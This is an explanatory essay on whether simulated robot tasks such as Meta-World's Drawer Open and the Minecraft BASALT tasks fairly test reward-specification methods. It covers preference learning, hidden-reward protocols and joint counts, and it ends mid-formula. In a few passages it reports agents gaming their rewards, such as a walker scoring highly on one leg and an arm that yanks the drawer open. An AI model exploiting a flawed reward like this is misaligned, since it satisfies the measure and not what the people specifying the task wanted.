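# Are simulated robotic manipulation tasks a fair test of reward-specification methods?

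## How are methods for specifying rewards usually tested?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that grades what it did, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect higher totals. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. Training pushes the program toward whatever behaviour this function rewards, so the function has to reward the right behaviour, but for many of the jobs people would like robots to do, nobody knows how to write such a function. Reward-specification methods are procedures for turning what people want into a reward function, whether an engineer writes it by hand or a program infers it from examples, human judgements or text. Researchers test many of these methods on simulated robots, often on arms that push, pull and pick things up. They disagree about whether success in these tests is evidence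 of anything beyond success on a toy problem.

### A simulated arm and a drawer

One example is Drawer Open, a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer. It is one of 50 tasks in *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a collection for a simulated version of a commercial robot arm called Sawyer. Drawer Open is a manipulation task, meaning one in which a robot moves or changes an object. Both the arm and the drawer are simulated, and a physics simulator called MuJoCo calculates how they move and touch from one small time step to the next.

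At each step, the learning program receives 39 numbers, including the position of the gripper, how far open it is, and the position of the drawer's handle. It returns three numbers for the direction in which to move the gripper and one for how hard to squeeze. The policy is the trained rule that turns the 39 numbers into these four. A rollout is one recorded attempt at the task, which lasts up to 500 steps in the experiments of Yu and colleagues.

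The reward function for Drawer Open fits on one line. In words, it is:

reward = 5 × (closeness of handle to target) + 5 × (closeness of gripper to handle)

Each closeness is a number between 0 and 1. The first reaches 1 when the handle is within 2 centimetres of where it should end up. The second reaches 1 when the gripper is within about a centimetre of the handle, with horizontal errors counting triple. Both decrease smoothly beyond those limits. An arm that merely touches the handle of a shut drawer therefore gets half of the maximum reward of 10 at every step. Without this partial reward, an untrained arm acting at random would rarely move the drawer and would have almost nothing to learn from. Researchers call a reward that gives this kind of partial credit dense. A sparse reward is given only when the task is complete. For example, *RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a suite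 of 100 tasks, gives +1 on completion and nothing before it.

Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 (0.99 in most of the Meta-World experiments) that makes later rewards count a little less.

Meta-World also includes a success check that is separate from the reward. An attempt at Drawer Open passes if the handle comes within 3 centimetres of the target. Published success rates are usually the share of attempts that pass this check.

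Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, divide the problem into what to achieve, which the reward function specifies, and how to achieve it, which the policy determines. Reward-specification methods deal with the first part.

### Where a reward function can come from

The oldest source of rewards is an engineer who writes them in code, as with the drawer formula. Writing such a formula takes more work than its length suggests. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the suite's first hand-written rewards would never have led to a high success rate, however well a program optimised them. The designers wrote about 50 new ones, and they could keep adding terms to a formula until a standard learning algorithm did well on it.

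Rewards can also come from demonstrations. Someone performs the task, perhaps by steering the arm, and the program searches for a reward function that rates those examples highly. For Drawer Open, *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) divides the task into grabbing the handle, opening the drawer to the target and holding it there.

Learning from preferences requires less of people. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one, and the program fits a reward function to these choices. The person has to recognise when the task is going well, but doesn't have to be able to do it.

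Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can replace the person. A common method, described in *MARVL* (2026), uses the similarity between the current camera image and a sentence describing the goal as a reward. Other methods have the model pick the better of two frames. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) compares two of these methods with its own, which uses lists instead of pairs. The model in *Large Reward Models* (2026) can make comparisons, estimate progress or judge whether the task is complete.

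Finally, a language model, instead of an engineer, can read a description of the task and write the reward function as a program. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) cites one example, a 2024 system called Eureka, whose paper is subtitled "human-level reward design via coding large language models".

### Hiding the reward

To find out whether one of these methods works, researchers mostly start from a task where a right answer already exists. For preference learning the test goes like this:

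1. Take an existing task with a reward function, such as Drawer Open.
2. Hide the reward function. The learning program still observes the arm and the drawer but no longer receives a grade.
3. Let the program make some rollouts, cut them into clips, and give pairs of clips to a simulated teacher. This is a short piece of code that adds up the hidden reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total.
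4. Fit a new reward function to the teacher's choices.
5. Train a policy on the new reward function, returning to step 3 for more comparisons as the behaviour changes.
6. Score the policy with the hidden reward or the built-in success check, and set the result beside that of a policy trained on the hidden reward directly.

Step 4 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Suppose the new reward function adds up to R(A) over clip A and R(B) over clip B. The model then puts the probability that the teacher prefers A at

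P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If the totals are 3 for A and 1 for B, the predicted probability that the teacher picks A is about 88%. If the teacher picks B, the fitting procedure adjusts the reward function to give that choice a higher probability. After a few hundred comparisons, clips in which the handle moves toward the target should score higher than clips in which the arm waves about beside it, even though the program has never had access to the formula.

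For step 6, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) divides the average return of the preference-trained policy by that of one trained on the true reward. A value of 1 means that the preference-trained policy did just as well without being given the true reward.

Tests of vision-language models change step 3. The judge looks at images, and the hidden reward can go unused until the final scoring. Some of these tests also use the task's reward during training. *MARVL* adds the model's score to the task's own reward, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds guidance from a model to the task's sparse reward, then scores the policy on that same sparse reward. Such experiments show whether a model can speed up learning, but they are weaker evidence that it could replace a reward specification, because training already included one.

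### The 2017 experiments

The current protocol comes largely from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers hid the rewards in eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games, and asked people to compare clips one to two seconds long. Most of the judges on the robot tasks were contractors who knew nothing about the method, and they took three to five seconds per comparison on average. The researchers also trained agents with a simulated teacher and, in the ordinary way, with the true reward.

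None of the eight robot tasks involved manipulation. The robots ran, hopped, swam, balanced poles or reached for a dot. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the simulated teacher, it did slightly better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more useful signals along the way. Human judgements ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant. There, people did better than the simulated teacher, apparently because their instructions told them to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The human results rest on a single run per task, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the tasks, so small differences deserve little weight.

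The Atari games were harder, and the judges made 5,500 comparisons for each. With simulated feedback, the program matched or nearly matched ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong but never did as well on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human feedback, it failed to get past the first level of Qbert.

Hiding a reward properly takes some care. The longer version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that many simulated tasks end when the robot falls over, so the program can learn that falling is bad even when it receives no reward. The researchers removed these early endings and blacked out the score in the Atari games. They also dropped the penalties for large motor forces from the robot tasks, because a person watching a clip cannot see force.

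Four years later, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) extended the protocol to manipulation, using six Meta-World tasks, including Drawer Open. With a simulated teacher, its method matched training on the true reward on all six. The design has changed little since. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses ten Meta-World tasks and up to 500 comparisons. At the larger budget, the methods it compares succeed on Drawer Open between 55% and 79% of the time. Its simulated teacher is a policy already trained to expert level, and clips are ranked by how probable their actions are under that policy, so the task's reward affects the labels indirectly. Ten people also supplied comparisons, but only for two tasks. *OPRIDE* (2026), which learns from preferences, and *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) also use Meta-World drawer tasks.

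### Why researchers like the test, and the catch

Human feedback for one run is inexpensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. But comparing methods reliably takes many runs. If a person spends three to five seconds on each label, 700 labels take 35 to 58 minutes, so testing one method on six tasks with ten runs per task would take 35 to 58 hours of labeling. Each rival method or changed setting that needs fresh labels would take the same time again, whereas a simulated teacher answers immediately.

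Simulation also allows exact scoring. *B-Pref* gives this as a main reason for simulating people, since nobody has access to a real person's reward function or can calculate how well a policy satisfies it. The benchmark deliberately makes its simulated teachers err, because real ones do. Simulation also lets any laboratory repeat an experiment. James and colleagues point out that this is hard with physical robots because every group has its own set-up, and that simulation removes the obstacle at the risk of producing solutions that work less well on real machines.

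Every task in such a test already has a reward function that someone was able to write. In Meta-World this is true by definition, because Yu and colleagues define a task as a reward function together with a starting position and a target position. A task for which nobody could write a reward function could not be included, yet reward-specification methods are meant for such tasks. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the ultimate purpose of human feedback is to "solve tasks for which no reward function is available", and Leike and colleagues make the same point about real-world work in general. This is one reason some researchers prefer to test on open-ended tasks in the video game Minecraft.

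Testing a method on tasks with easily written rewards is a problem to the extent that the method benefits from that ease. The rewards in the 2017 robot tasks were very simple, mostly linear functions of quantities such as position and speed. The researchers acknowledged that a simpler learning procedure would have been enough for these tasks alone. They used a neural network so that the method would carry over to more complex rewards, and nothing in its design depends on a short formula existing. That is a fair defence of the algorithm but a weaker one of the human feedback. The contractors judging the one-legged Hopper were told to look first at whether the centre of the robot moved to the right, and to break ties by how high the centre was. These instructions are close to a reward function in plain English. The judges were passing on a specification that someone else had already worked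 out, so the experiment could not show what happens when judges are unsure what they want.

Christiano and colleagues went beyond the protocol by teaching robots two behaviours for which the benchmark had no reward function. They taught Hopper to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, and another robot to run on one leg with 800. But the researchers gave the feedback themselves, and their evidence of success is a set of videos. Videos are probably good enough for a backflip, since anyone can recognise one, but they don't provide a score for ranking two methods.

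Scoring with the hidden reward also assumes that this reward is right. In *PEBBLE*, a two-legged simulated walker trained on the benchmark's own reward reached the maximum score while using only one leg, and it took 200 human comparisons to get a natural walk. The benchmark's reward could not have measured that improvement. The same problem arises in drawer tasks. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) contains a drawer task whose hand-written rules fail the robot for grasping the wrong handle, letting go too soon or opening the drawer too fast. Meta-World's check has no rule about speed, so an arm that yanks the drawer open passes just like one that eases it open. The yank may even earn more total reward, because the handle then spends more of the rollout at its target.

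## What makes a test environment a toy, and who says simulated robotics is one?

A toy environment is a test setting so simplified that we learn little about the problem of interest from success in it. Whether a task like Drawer Open is a toy therefore depends on which problem it is meant to represent. A setting can be simple in some respects but demanding in others, and arguments about simulated robots involve at least five kinds of simplicity.

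A simulator's physics may be cruder than the real world's. MuJoCo, for example, only approximates the contact between a gripper and a handle, so a policy that relies on the approximation can fail on a real drawer with a sticky runner.

A test environment may be a toy because its control complexity is low, meaning that it is easy to find actions that achieve a goal once the goal is given. In Drawer Open, the policy moves the gripper directly and doesn't have to work out what each joint should do. The task would be harder with an interface that made the policy control each joint. Anthropic, an AI company, tested chat models on a range of robot bodies and found that scores depended as much on the body and the control interface as on the model.

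Simulation may make perception too easy. In Drawer Open, the learner receives the exact position of the handle, with no shadows or obstructions. This affects reward methods as well as policies, because a reward function that receives exact positions only has to use the relevant ones, whereas a vision-language model has to determine from images whether the drawer is open.

The goal may be easy to state. Specification complexity is how hard it is to state a goal so that achieving it gives people what they wanted. One line of code comes close to stating such a goal for Drawer Open.

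Finally, a test environment may be a toy because it offers few ways to go wrong. The simulated drawer has no glass of water on it and no child's fingers near it, so a program that has misunderstood the task can't do much harm. There are also few other goals the program could plausibly have learned.

Two tasks in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build in a world of blocks, show that how hard a task is to do can differ greatly from how hard it is to write a reward for. One is to get a diamond. A program can check for success by looking in the player's inventory, but the player first has to chop wood, make tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, cite an earlier finding that people given 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe collect diamonds in only 15% of attempts. After training on recorded human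 play, their own agent got a diamond in 5.5% of hour-long attempts, nearly eight times the rate of the best comparable agent before it. The other task is to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, published thousands of recordings of people doing this. They took 84 seconds on average and finished 98% of the time, but there is no obvious way to write a formula for "scenic".

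The last two properties matter most for testing a reward-specification method, because such a method is supposed to convey a goal. A test can still be useful if its physics is crude, but if the goal can be written in one line, even excellent physics won't make the test useful.

### Few goals and a ready-made reward

No single text seems to have started the dispute. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), who organised the Minecraft tasks called BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), make a detailed version of the critics' case in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. They note that researchers often designed the standard benchmarks to be hard for reinforcement learning. This difficulty doesn't make them good tests of whether a program can learn what people want, because the environment itself may reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent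 that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so agents that seek out novelty tend to score well even if they never receive a reward. Similarly, a simulated Hopper can collect a respectable score by standing still.

Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, argued in a 2021 newsletter that Atari and MuJoCo tasks often have only a few reasonable goals. In Pong, for example, you either hit the ball back or you die. A test of goal learning needs an environment where the program being tested could have pursued many other goals, and a task whose reward function is hard to write. Shah concluded that people have to do the grading, because a program that could grade the task could also serve as the reward.

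Shah also had two complaints about how researchers use these benchmarks. They adjust the settings of their methods by checking the true reward, which is impossible on a task without one, so published results may overstate how well the methods work. They also tend to use demonstrations from trained programs instead of people. Shah cited experiments by Orsini and colleagues, some of them on simulated manipulation tasks, in which the best configuration of an imitation method depended on whether people or programs had supplied the demonstrations. Shah acknowledged not having checked these results closely.

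Shah's examples are Pong and Hopper, but the complaint about ready-made rewards applies almost unchanged to a robot arm task like Drawer Open, since every Meta-World task comes with a reward formula. The complaint about leaked goals applies less well. An arm that waves about beside the drawer doesn't fall over or die, so survival doesn't teach it to pull the handle. Even for robots that do fall, Christiano and colleagues had already fixed this problem in 2017 by removing early episode endings.

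The shortage of alternative goals is harder to fix, though one reader of the newsletter suggested keeping Pong but changing the aim, for instance so that both players try to lose. A drawer task could be varied in a similar way, by having the arm leave the drawer ajar or open it without rattling the contents. This would add goals that a program could mistake for the intended one, but many of them would still be easy to write down, so Shah's other requirement would not be met.

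A result on one simple task also may not carry over to another version of the same task. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared algorithms on different implementations of Hopper and found that conclusions from one did not hold on the others. It tested reinforcement learning algorithms, not reward methods, but a reward method tested on a single version of Hopper runs the same risk.

### Four tasks and human judges

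BASALT's tasks each come with a short description in English and no reward function:

- **FindCave:** explore a plain until you find a natural cave.
- **MakeWaterfall:** create a waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it.
- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** build a pen beside a village house and lure in two animals of the same kind so that they could breed.
- **BuildVillageHouse:** build a house in the style of its neighbours without damaging the village.

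BASALT's physics are more toy-like than those of any MuJoCo arm. Shah and colleagues explain that one bucket of water makes a large waterfall and two give the player an endless supply. The tasks are difficult because an agent must interpret words such as "scenic" and "style" and avoid wrecking the village, which it could easily do while clearing space for a house.

Human judges read the task description, watch videos of two agents attempting the task in the same world, and pick the one that did better. TrueSkill, a system for rating game players from their match results, converts these choices into a score for each agent. The organisers then rescale the scores within each task and average them over the four tasks. They expected the judging to cost about $100 per entry.

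Entrants could use almost any method, including writing a reward function by hand. The main restriction was that they could not extract hidden information from the Minecraft simulator, because a real-world robot has no such source. The organisers expected that entrants would need to use and improve methods of learning from human feedback to perform well.

### What happened in 2021 and 2022

About 300 people registered in 2021, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55 for the top three teams, against −0.21 for a baseline that imitated recorded human play. The top three were so close that the organisers thought a second round of judging might reorder them. No team made much progress on the house-building task. The best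 agents succeeded far less often than people even at finding caves, which was meant to be the easy task.

The winning team, KAIROS, came first because of its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task. The team divided each task into stages by hand and scripted several of them. It also trained an image classifier on about 82,000 human-labelled pictures, which the agent used to identify what it was looking at and so which stage came next. The runner-up, obsidian, relied entirely on imitating the demonstrations.

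NotYourRL, which placed third, came much closer to the usual preference-learning experiment. The team fitted a reward function to choices between pairs of clips, and it predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. Yet training on this reward brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out of the final entry. Short of time, the team had generated the choices by rule instead of collecting human judgements, ranking human play above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. A reward function could do well on such pairs by distinguishing people from bots, without learning much about the tasks themselves, such as making a waterfall. None of the top teams used live human feedback, so the competition provided little evidence about how well such feedback works.

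In 2022 the entrants could start from VPT, an OpenAI model that could already move around and explore in Minecraft. Sixty-three teams took part. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that GoUp won with an average score of 0.73, ahead of UniTeam in second place with 0.13. Two human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17. GoUp wrote ordinary code for every part of a task that a person could describe precisely, and used machine learning for the rest, such as spotting animals or finding a place for a fence.

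Two other teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, tried to learn reward functions from human preferences. They scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the imitation baseline's −0.32. Both still won research prizes, because the organisers had set some money aside for interesting ideas. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually a way to rank highly in such a competition without following its intent.

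GoUp's victory counts against the organisers' expectation that good performance would require better learning from feedback, although GoUp used human demonstrations and labelled images, and the judges rated both human experts far above it. The results also cast doubt on BASALT as a measure of how well a program has understood a request, because an agent may do badly without having misunderstood the goal. According to Milani and colleagues, the 2022 agents differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The proposal had described the same problem in the first imitation baseline, which went to waterfalls but rarely made one, presumably because pouring water accounts for a tiny fraction of the recorded actions.

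### BASALT now

In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues turned the competition into a standing benchmark, with 361 hours of demonstrations and 3,049 human comparisons covering 17 agents, including the two experts. The comparisons took 273 hours, or about five minutes each, because the judges also answered detailed questions and explained their choices in writing. Judges in the 2017 robot experiments needed only a few seconds per comparison. The benchmark requires human judges for final evaluations, but it also includes an extra task with a reward function, making a diamond shovel, so that researchers can test ideas quickly.

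Ryu and colleagues returned to the four tasks in October 2026 with a method called Mirror, which uses no reward function. They fine-tuned a video model on recordings of people doing the task, and it predicts what the screen should show next. A second model learns, through the agent's own play, which key presses and mouse movements produce that result. After five hours of play, Mirror did better than every earlier method in the comparison that didn't rely on hand-written scripts.

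The researchers used objective criteria in 11 test worlds instead of human judges, which they said was for fairness. An agent passes FindCave by entering a cave or ravine. It passes MakeWaterfall by placing the water and having the waterfall in view when the attempt ends, whether or not the view is scenic. The table lists the agents' success rates beside the judges' scores from 2022.

| Task | GoUp, judges' score | Two human experts, judges' scores | GoUp, success rate | Mirror, success rate | Humans, success rate |
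|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 0.31 | 1.94, 2.52 | 36% | 82% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 1.21 | 1.94, 2.42 | 36% | 36% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0.28 | 2.52, 2.46 | 18% | 0% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 1.11 | 2.28, 2.34 | 91% | 0% | 100% |

With 11 worlds, a single success changes a success rate by nine percentage points, so small differences mean little. Caves are close to solved, but no learning-based method in the comparison has managed the pen or the house. GoUp's script does almost as well as people on the house by the objective criteria, but the judges scored the script 1.11 and the humans about 2.3. The two scales can't be converted into each other, and the judges may have been reacting to several things, possibly including the style of the house and the state of the village, which the task description told them to consider.

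By Shah's argument, criteria as simple as "has entered a cave" could also serve as reward functions. The 2026 results are good evidence that agents have become more competent in Minecraft, but weaker evidence about fuzzy goals, because the fuzzy part of the waterfall task did not affect the score.

### The case for simple tests

Some of the researchers who criticize simulated benchmarks in the BASALT proposal also use them. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan helped write the proposal and, in the same year, *B-Pref*, which uses simulated teachers. Stuart Russell also helped write the proposal, and he helped create a suite of tasks far simpler than any robot-arm task.

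That suite comes from *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020). *DERAIL* argues that complex, realistic benchmarks are slow and unreliable, and that when a method fails on one, it is hard to tell why. Its tasks are modeled on unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. Each task should be as small as possible and test a single ability or a single known fault. The suite is meant to complement realistic tests, not replace them.

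One pair of tasks in DERAIL has only three states, and the agent can either keep going until time runs out or end the attempt early. Every step earns +1 in the first task, so the agent should keep going, and -1 in the second, so it should stop at once. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL, a well-known imitation method, on both tasks. Two matched the expert when the right choice was to continue but did worse than random when it was to stop. The third had the opposite bias. On a robot whose attempt ends when it falls, a built-in preference for long attempts would look like skill at balancing. Freire and colleagues and BASALT's organisers both cite earlier work on this problem by Kostrikov and colleagues. BASALT's organisers responded by moving to an open world, while Freire and colleagues built tasks small enough to expose the bias.

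DERAIL also found a weakness in an implementation of the 2017 preference-learning method. In a task called Branching, the agent makes ten choices between two options, and a single mistake leads to a dead end, so only one path in 1,024 earns any reward. The preference method did worse than methods that learned from demonstrations, because they could copy the expert's path while it had to find the path first.

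Freire and colleagues suspect a trap in the way the method collects its comparisons:

1. The policy stumbles on a good state that it has never visited before.
2. The learned reward for that state is more or less arbitrary, and is likely to be lower than the reward for familiar, fairly good states.
3. Training therefore steers the policy away from the new state.
4. The teacher sees few clips of it and gets little chance to correct the mistake.

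Of the three remedies they tried, making a tenth of the actions random while collecting clips gave the most stable results. A bonus for unusual behaviour helped in Branching but did badly on two tasks with large state spaces, apparently because the agent explored too much. These two effects would have been hard to separate in a realistic environment.

Another task shows a limit of demonstrations themselves. The expert starts at the top of a small tree of choices and goes to the best end point. The learner starts partway down a different branch and can't reach that end point. The demonstrations contain no information about which of its two remaining options is better, but comparisons between those options would. So a task with seven states can show what a given kind of feedback leaves out.

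All of DERAIL's tasks have a known reward, and its preference labels come from that reward, so passing them is only weak evidence that a method could cope with a person who can't say exactly what they want. Failing a task is still informative, because each task is so small that there are few possible explanations for the failure.

### Hard to do, easy to check

Robotics researchers have good reason not to regard manipulation as a toy problem. *A Survey* (2025), a review of robot learning with simulators, says dexterous manipulation, the precise handling of objects with a human-like hand, has been a core challenge of the field for decades. *DexSuite* (2026) argues that robots will need such hands to work in places built for people, and that benchmarks should treat them as a main target. It also defends simulation because large-scale experiments on hardware are slow and prone to failure. *HumanoidBench*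 (2024) puts two dexterous hands on a simulated humanoid, which has to complete long tasks with its whole body.

These are claims about control complexity, and both they and the BASALT critique can be right about the same task. The nine tasks in *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026) are an example. Each requires a humanoid to walk to an object and then handle it, which is difficult because a small error in where the robot stands can put the object out of reach. Yet each task also has a yes-or-no success condition that its designers could already write in code. The tasks are therefore a serious test for someone studying balance and reach, but may be a toy for someone studying how to convey a goal that is hard to write down.

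### Is there a standard benchmark for learning values?

In a comment thread on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work, one participant was surprised to find no standard public benchmark for value learning. Value learning here means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Another participant replied that there was no single standard, though the MuJoCo and Atari tasks came closest, and that researchers also made their own variants or used real robots or virtual reality. Lee and colleagues had already written, when they introduced *B-Pref*, that preference learning had no commonly adopted benchmark.

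The first participant answered that none of these examples was the right kind of thing, and set out conditions for the simplest acceptable benchmark:

1. People play a video game with a score that a computer can calculate exactly. They are new to the game and really trying to win, but they play badly enough that copying them would give poor results.
2. The program receives everything the players saw and did, but not their rewards.
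3. It then plays in their place, still without rewards and preferably with the score hidden from the screen.
4. Its task is to maximise the true reward.
5. The rules are precise and available to anyone who wants to test a method.

A harder version adds a second player, controlled by the program under test. The program has to help a simulated copy of the human without access to the recordings or the rewards, and it succeeds if the human's score goes up. The participant had not seen this setup in any paper.

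The other side said that the simpler version more or less existed. Papers had already inferred rewards from video-game play, at least with trained programs as the demonstrators, and two Atari datasets contained human play. They guessed that so few people used them because interest had shifted to comparisons and language feedback, and many value-learning researchers had moved on to language models. A third participant called the proposal reasonable but unlikely to be a priority, and did not expect an inability to learn human values to be a problem for advanced AI.

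These conditions conflict with BASALT's. The forum participant wanted an exact reward because it would reveal when a program was maximising a flawed substitute for the real goal, even if its behaviour looked convincing. Shah wanted tasks without an exact reward because real tasks don't come with one. They agree that the evidence about the goal should come from people. Drawer Open, tested in the usual way, has the hidden reward and exact scoring that the forum participant asked for, but its teacher is a short program rather than a person.

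## Does a robot with more joints make a harder test of a reward method?

A more complicated robot would make Drawer Open look less like a toy task, but extra joints mostly don't make the goal harder to convey. A robotic hand with two dozen joints is far harder to control than an arm with a two-fingered gripper, so success with the hand is more impressive as robotics. It is better evidence about a reward-specification method only if the goal is also harder to convey.

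### Counting joints

Joint count is the number of movable joints in a robot. Researchers also quote its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of separate ways it can move, and its action dimension, the number of values the policy has to choose at each step. These figures can differ for the same robot:

| Robot | Joints | Degrees of freedom | Action dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch arm | 7 | 7 | 4 |
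| Shadow Hand | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| MuJoCo humanoid | 17 | 23 | 17 |

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of simulated tasks for the Fetch arm and the Shadow Hand, a human-like hand with five fingers. The Fetch policy controls the gripper's movement rather than each joint, so it needs only four values, as in Drawer Open. The Shadow Hand policy controls 20 joints, because the hand's other four can't move independently. The standard simulated humanoid has 17 hinges, each driven by a motor, according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page. Its torso can also move in three directions and rotate about three axes, for a total of 23 degrees of freedom.

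The figures also depend on how the hand is driven and mounted. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation* (2016), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues drove a Shadow Hand skeleton with compressed air, so their controller had to set 40 valves to move the same 24 joints. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) lists up to 30 degrees of freedom for a simulated Shadow Hand on a moving arm.

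### What more joints do to training

More joints usually give the learning program more to search through. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained to turn objects with a Shadow Hand. At every step, the policy chose one of 11 settings for each of 20 values, which allows 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, different commands. The Fetch arm's four values, with 11 settings each, would allow 14,641. Training can build on small improvements instead of trying every combination. But with more joints, it has to adjust more things at once, and a bad movement of one finger can spoil a good movement of another.

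Other features of a task can matter more than the number of joints. Plappert and colleagues used the same hand, controlled by the same 20 values, for all of their hand tasks. In the easiest one, the hand moves its fingertips to target positions in the air. This goal takes 15 numbers to describe, three for each fingertip, but the task is fairly easy to learn. The goal of turning a pen takes at most seven numbers, yet no method they tested fully solved that task. The pen easily falls off the hand or gets stuck between the fingers. A small change in the command only slightly changes where a fingertip moving through the air ends up, but once the finger is touching a pen, the same change can determine whether the pen turns or drops.

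Sparse feedback also makes the hand tasks difficult. They give a reward of 0 when the goal is met and −1 at every other step. DDPG, a standard algorithm, often learned nothing from this. With the same hand, tasks and rewards, it did much better when combined with hindsight experience replay, which reuses a failed attempt by treating wherever the object ended up as if it had been the goal.

A task with no joints can also be hard if it has a long horizon, meaning the agent waits a long time to find out whether its actions were right. DERAIL's Branching task, which has a chain of ten choices, is an example.

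### One arm with two to six joints

Lewis, Moll and Kavraki (2019), in *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?*, varied the joint count directly. They simulated a UR5, a commercial arm with six joints, and let the policy control between two and six of them. The job was a Reacher task, in which the arm has to bring its tip to a target point. The reward function was the same throughout:

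reward = −(distance from tip to target) − (size of action)² + 100 if the tip is within 10 centimetres of the target

Each training run used DDPG with hindsight experience replay and lasted 20,000 attempts of up to two simulated seconds each. After every 100 attempts, the researchers tested the policy on 100 targets. They repeated each experiment five times.

When targets could be anywhere within reach, the program learned to control two joints well. With three to six joints, its success rate levelled off at about 40% of targets. Training generally took longer with six joints than with three, but the final results were no worse.

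Moving the targets had a much larger effect. When the researchers confined them to a box around the base of the arm, success fell to about 20%. With a box starting half a metre in front of the base, success rose to nearly 100% within 1,000 attempts in all five runs with three joints and four of the five with six. The box's size doesn't seem to explain the difference. The front box was only about half as large as the one around the base, but success was similar with a taller version that would have been slightly larger than the one around the base. Of the regions they tried, the front box is most like the one existing Reacher benchmarks use, so those benchmarks may make reaching look easier than it is.

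In the study, going from two joints to three made the task much harder. Adding the last three joints barely changed it, because on a UR5 they mainly determine which way the tip points, and the reward didn't depend on that. The study used one arm and one algorithm, so these results don't show that joints are unimportant in general.

Success ranged from about 20% to nearly 100% with a single reward function, so a preference-learning method that recovered this function perfectly would look poor with one box and excellent with the other.

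### Humanoids and weighted sums

Robots with many joints can also be easier to control than they look. In 2017, researchers commonly used neural networks for the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots swim, hop or walk. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues replaced the network with a linear policy, which sets each motor to a weighted sum of the robot's observations plus a constant. Their linear policy for the humanoid scored 6,440 once they removed the randomness from its actions, compared with 6,482 for a published neural network. Linear policies were competitive on most of the six robots they tried.

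Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the training as well. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Start with every weight at zero.
2. Pick a random set of small changes to the weights. Run the robot once with the changes added and once with them subtracted.
3. Do the same for several other random sets, then shift the weights in the directions that earned more reward.
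4. Repeat from step 2.

With a few refinements, such as rescaling the observations, this produced humanoid policies that scored over 11,500, the highest reported at the time. On one machine with 48 processors, half of 100 training runs reached a score of 6,000 within 21 minutes.

Joint count was a poor predictor of how often training would fail. About 70% of runs succeeded on the humanoid, but only 20% did on Walker2d, a flat two-legged robot with far fewer joints. But the humanoid needed about 143,000 attempts to reach the researchers' target score, while the best version of the method needed 24,000 on Walker2d.

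A high score didn't always mean good walking. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that policies trained in the usual way worked only in situations close to those in their training. After a small push, the walker would fall over and couldn't get up. Training from a wider variety of starting positions helped. Mania and colleagues also criticised how people interpreted the scores. The humanoid earns 5 points for every time step it stays upright, so it can collect nearly 5,000 by standing still for a full 1,000-step attempt. Rajeswaran and colleagues had used 5,280 as a threshold for learning the task, although they also checked by eye that policies at this level could walk.

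The results show that 23 degrees of freedom are not enough to make a benchmark difficult, even as a test of control alone. None of these robots had to handle an object, though, so the results don't suggest that a weighted sum could control a robot well enough to turn a pen.

### Turning a cube and clearing a table

The gap between control complexity and specification complexity is easiest to see when the robot with fewer joints has the harder goal. In the main task of Andrychowicz and colleagues, a cube lies on the palm of the Shadow Hand, and the hand has to turn it to a target orientation. The reward at each step is the progress made:

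reward = dₜ − dₜ₊₁

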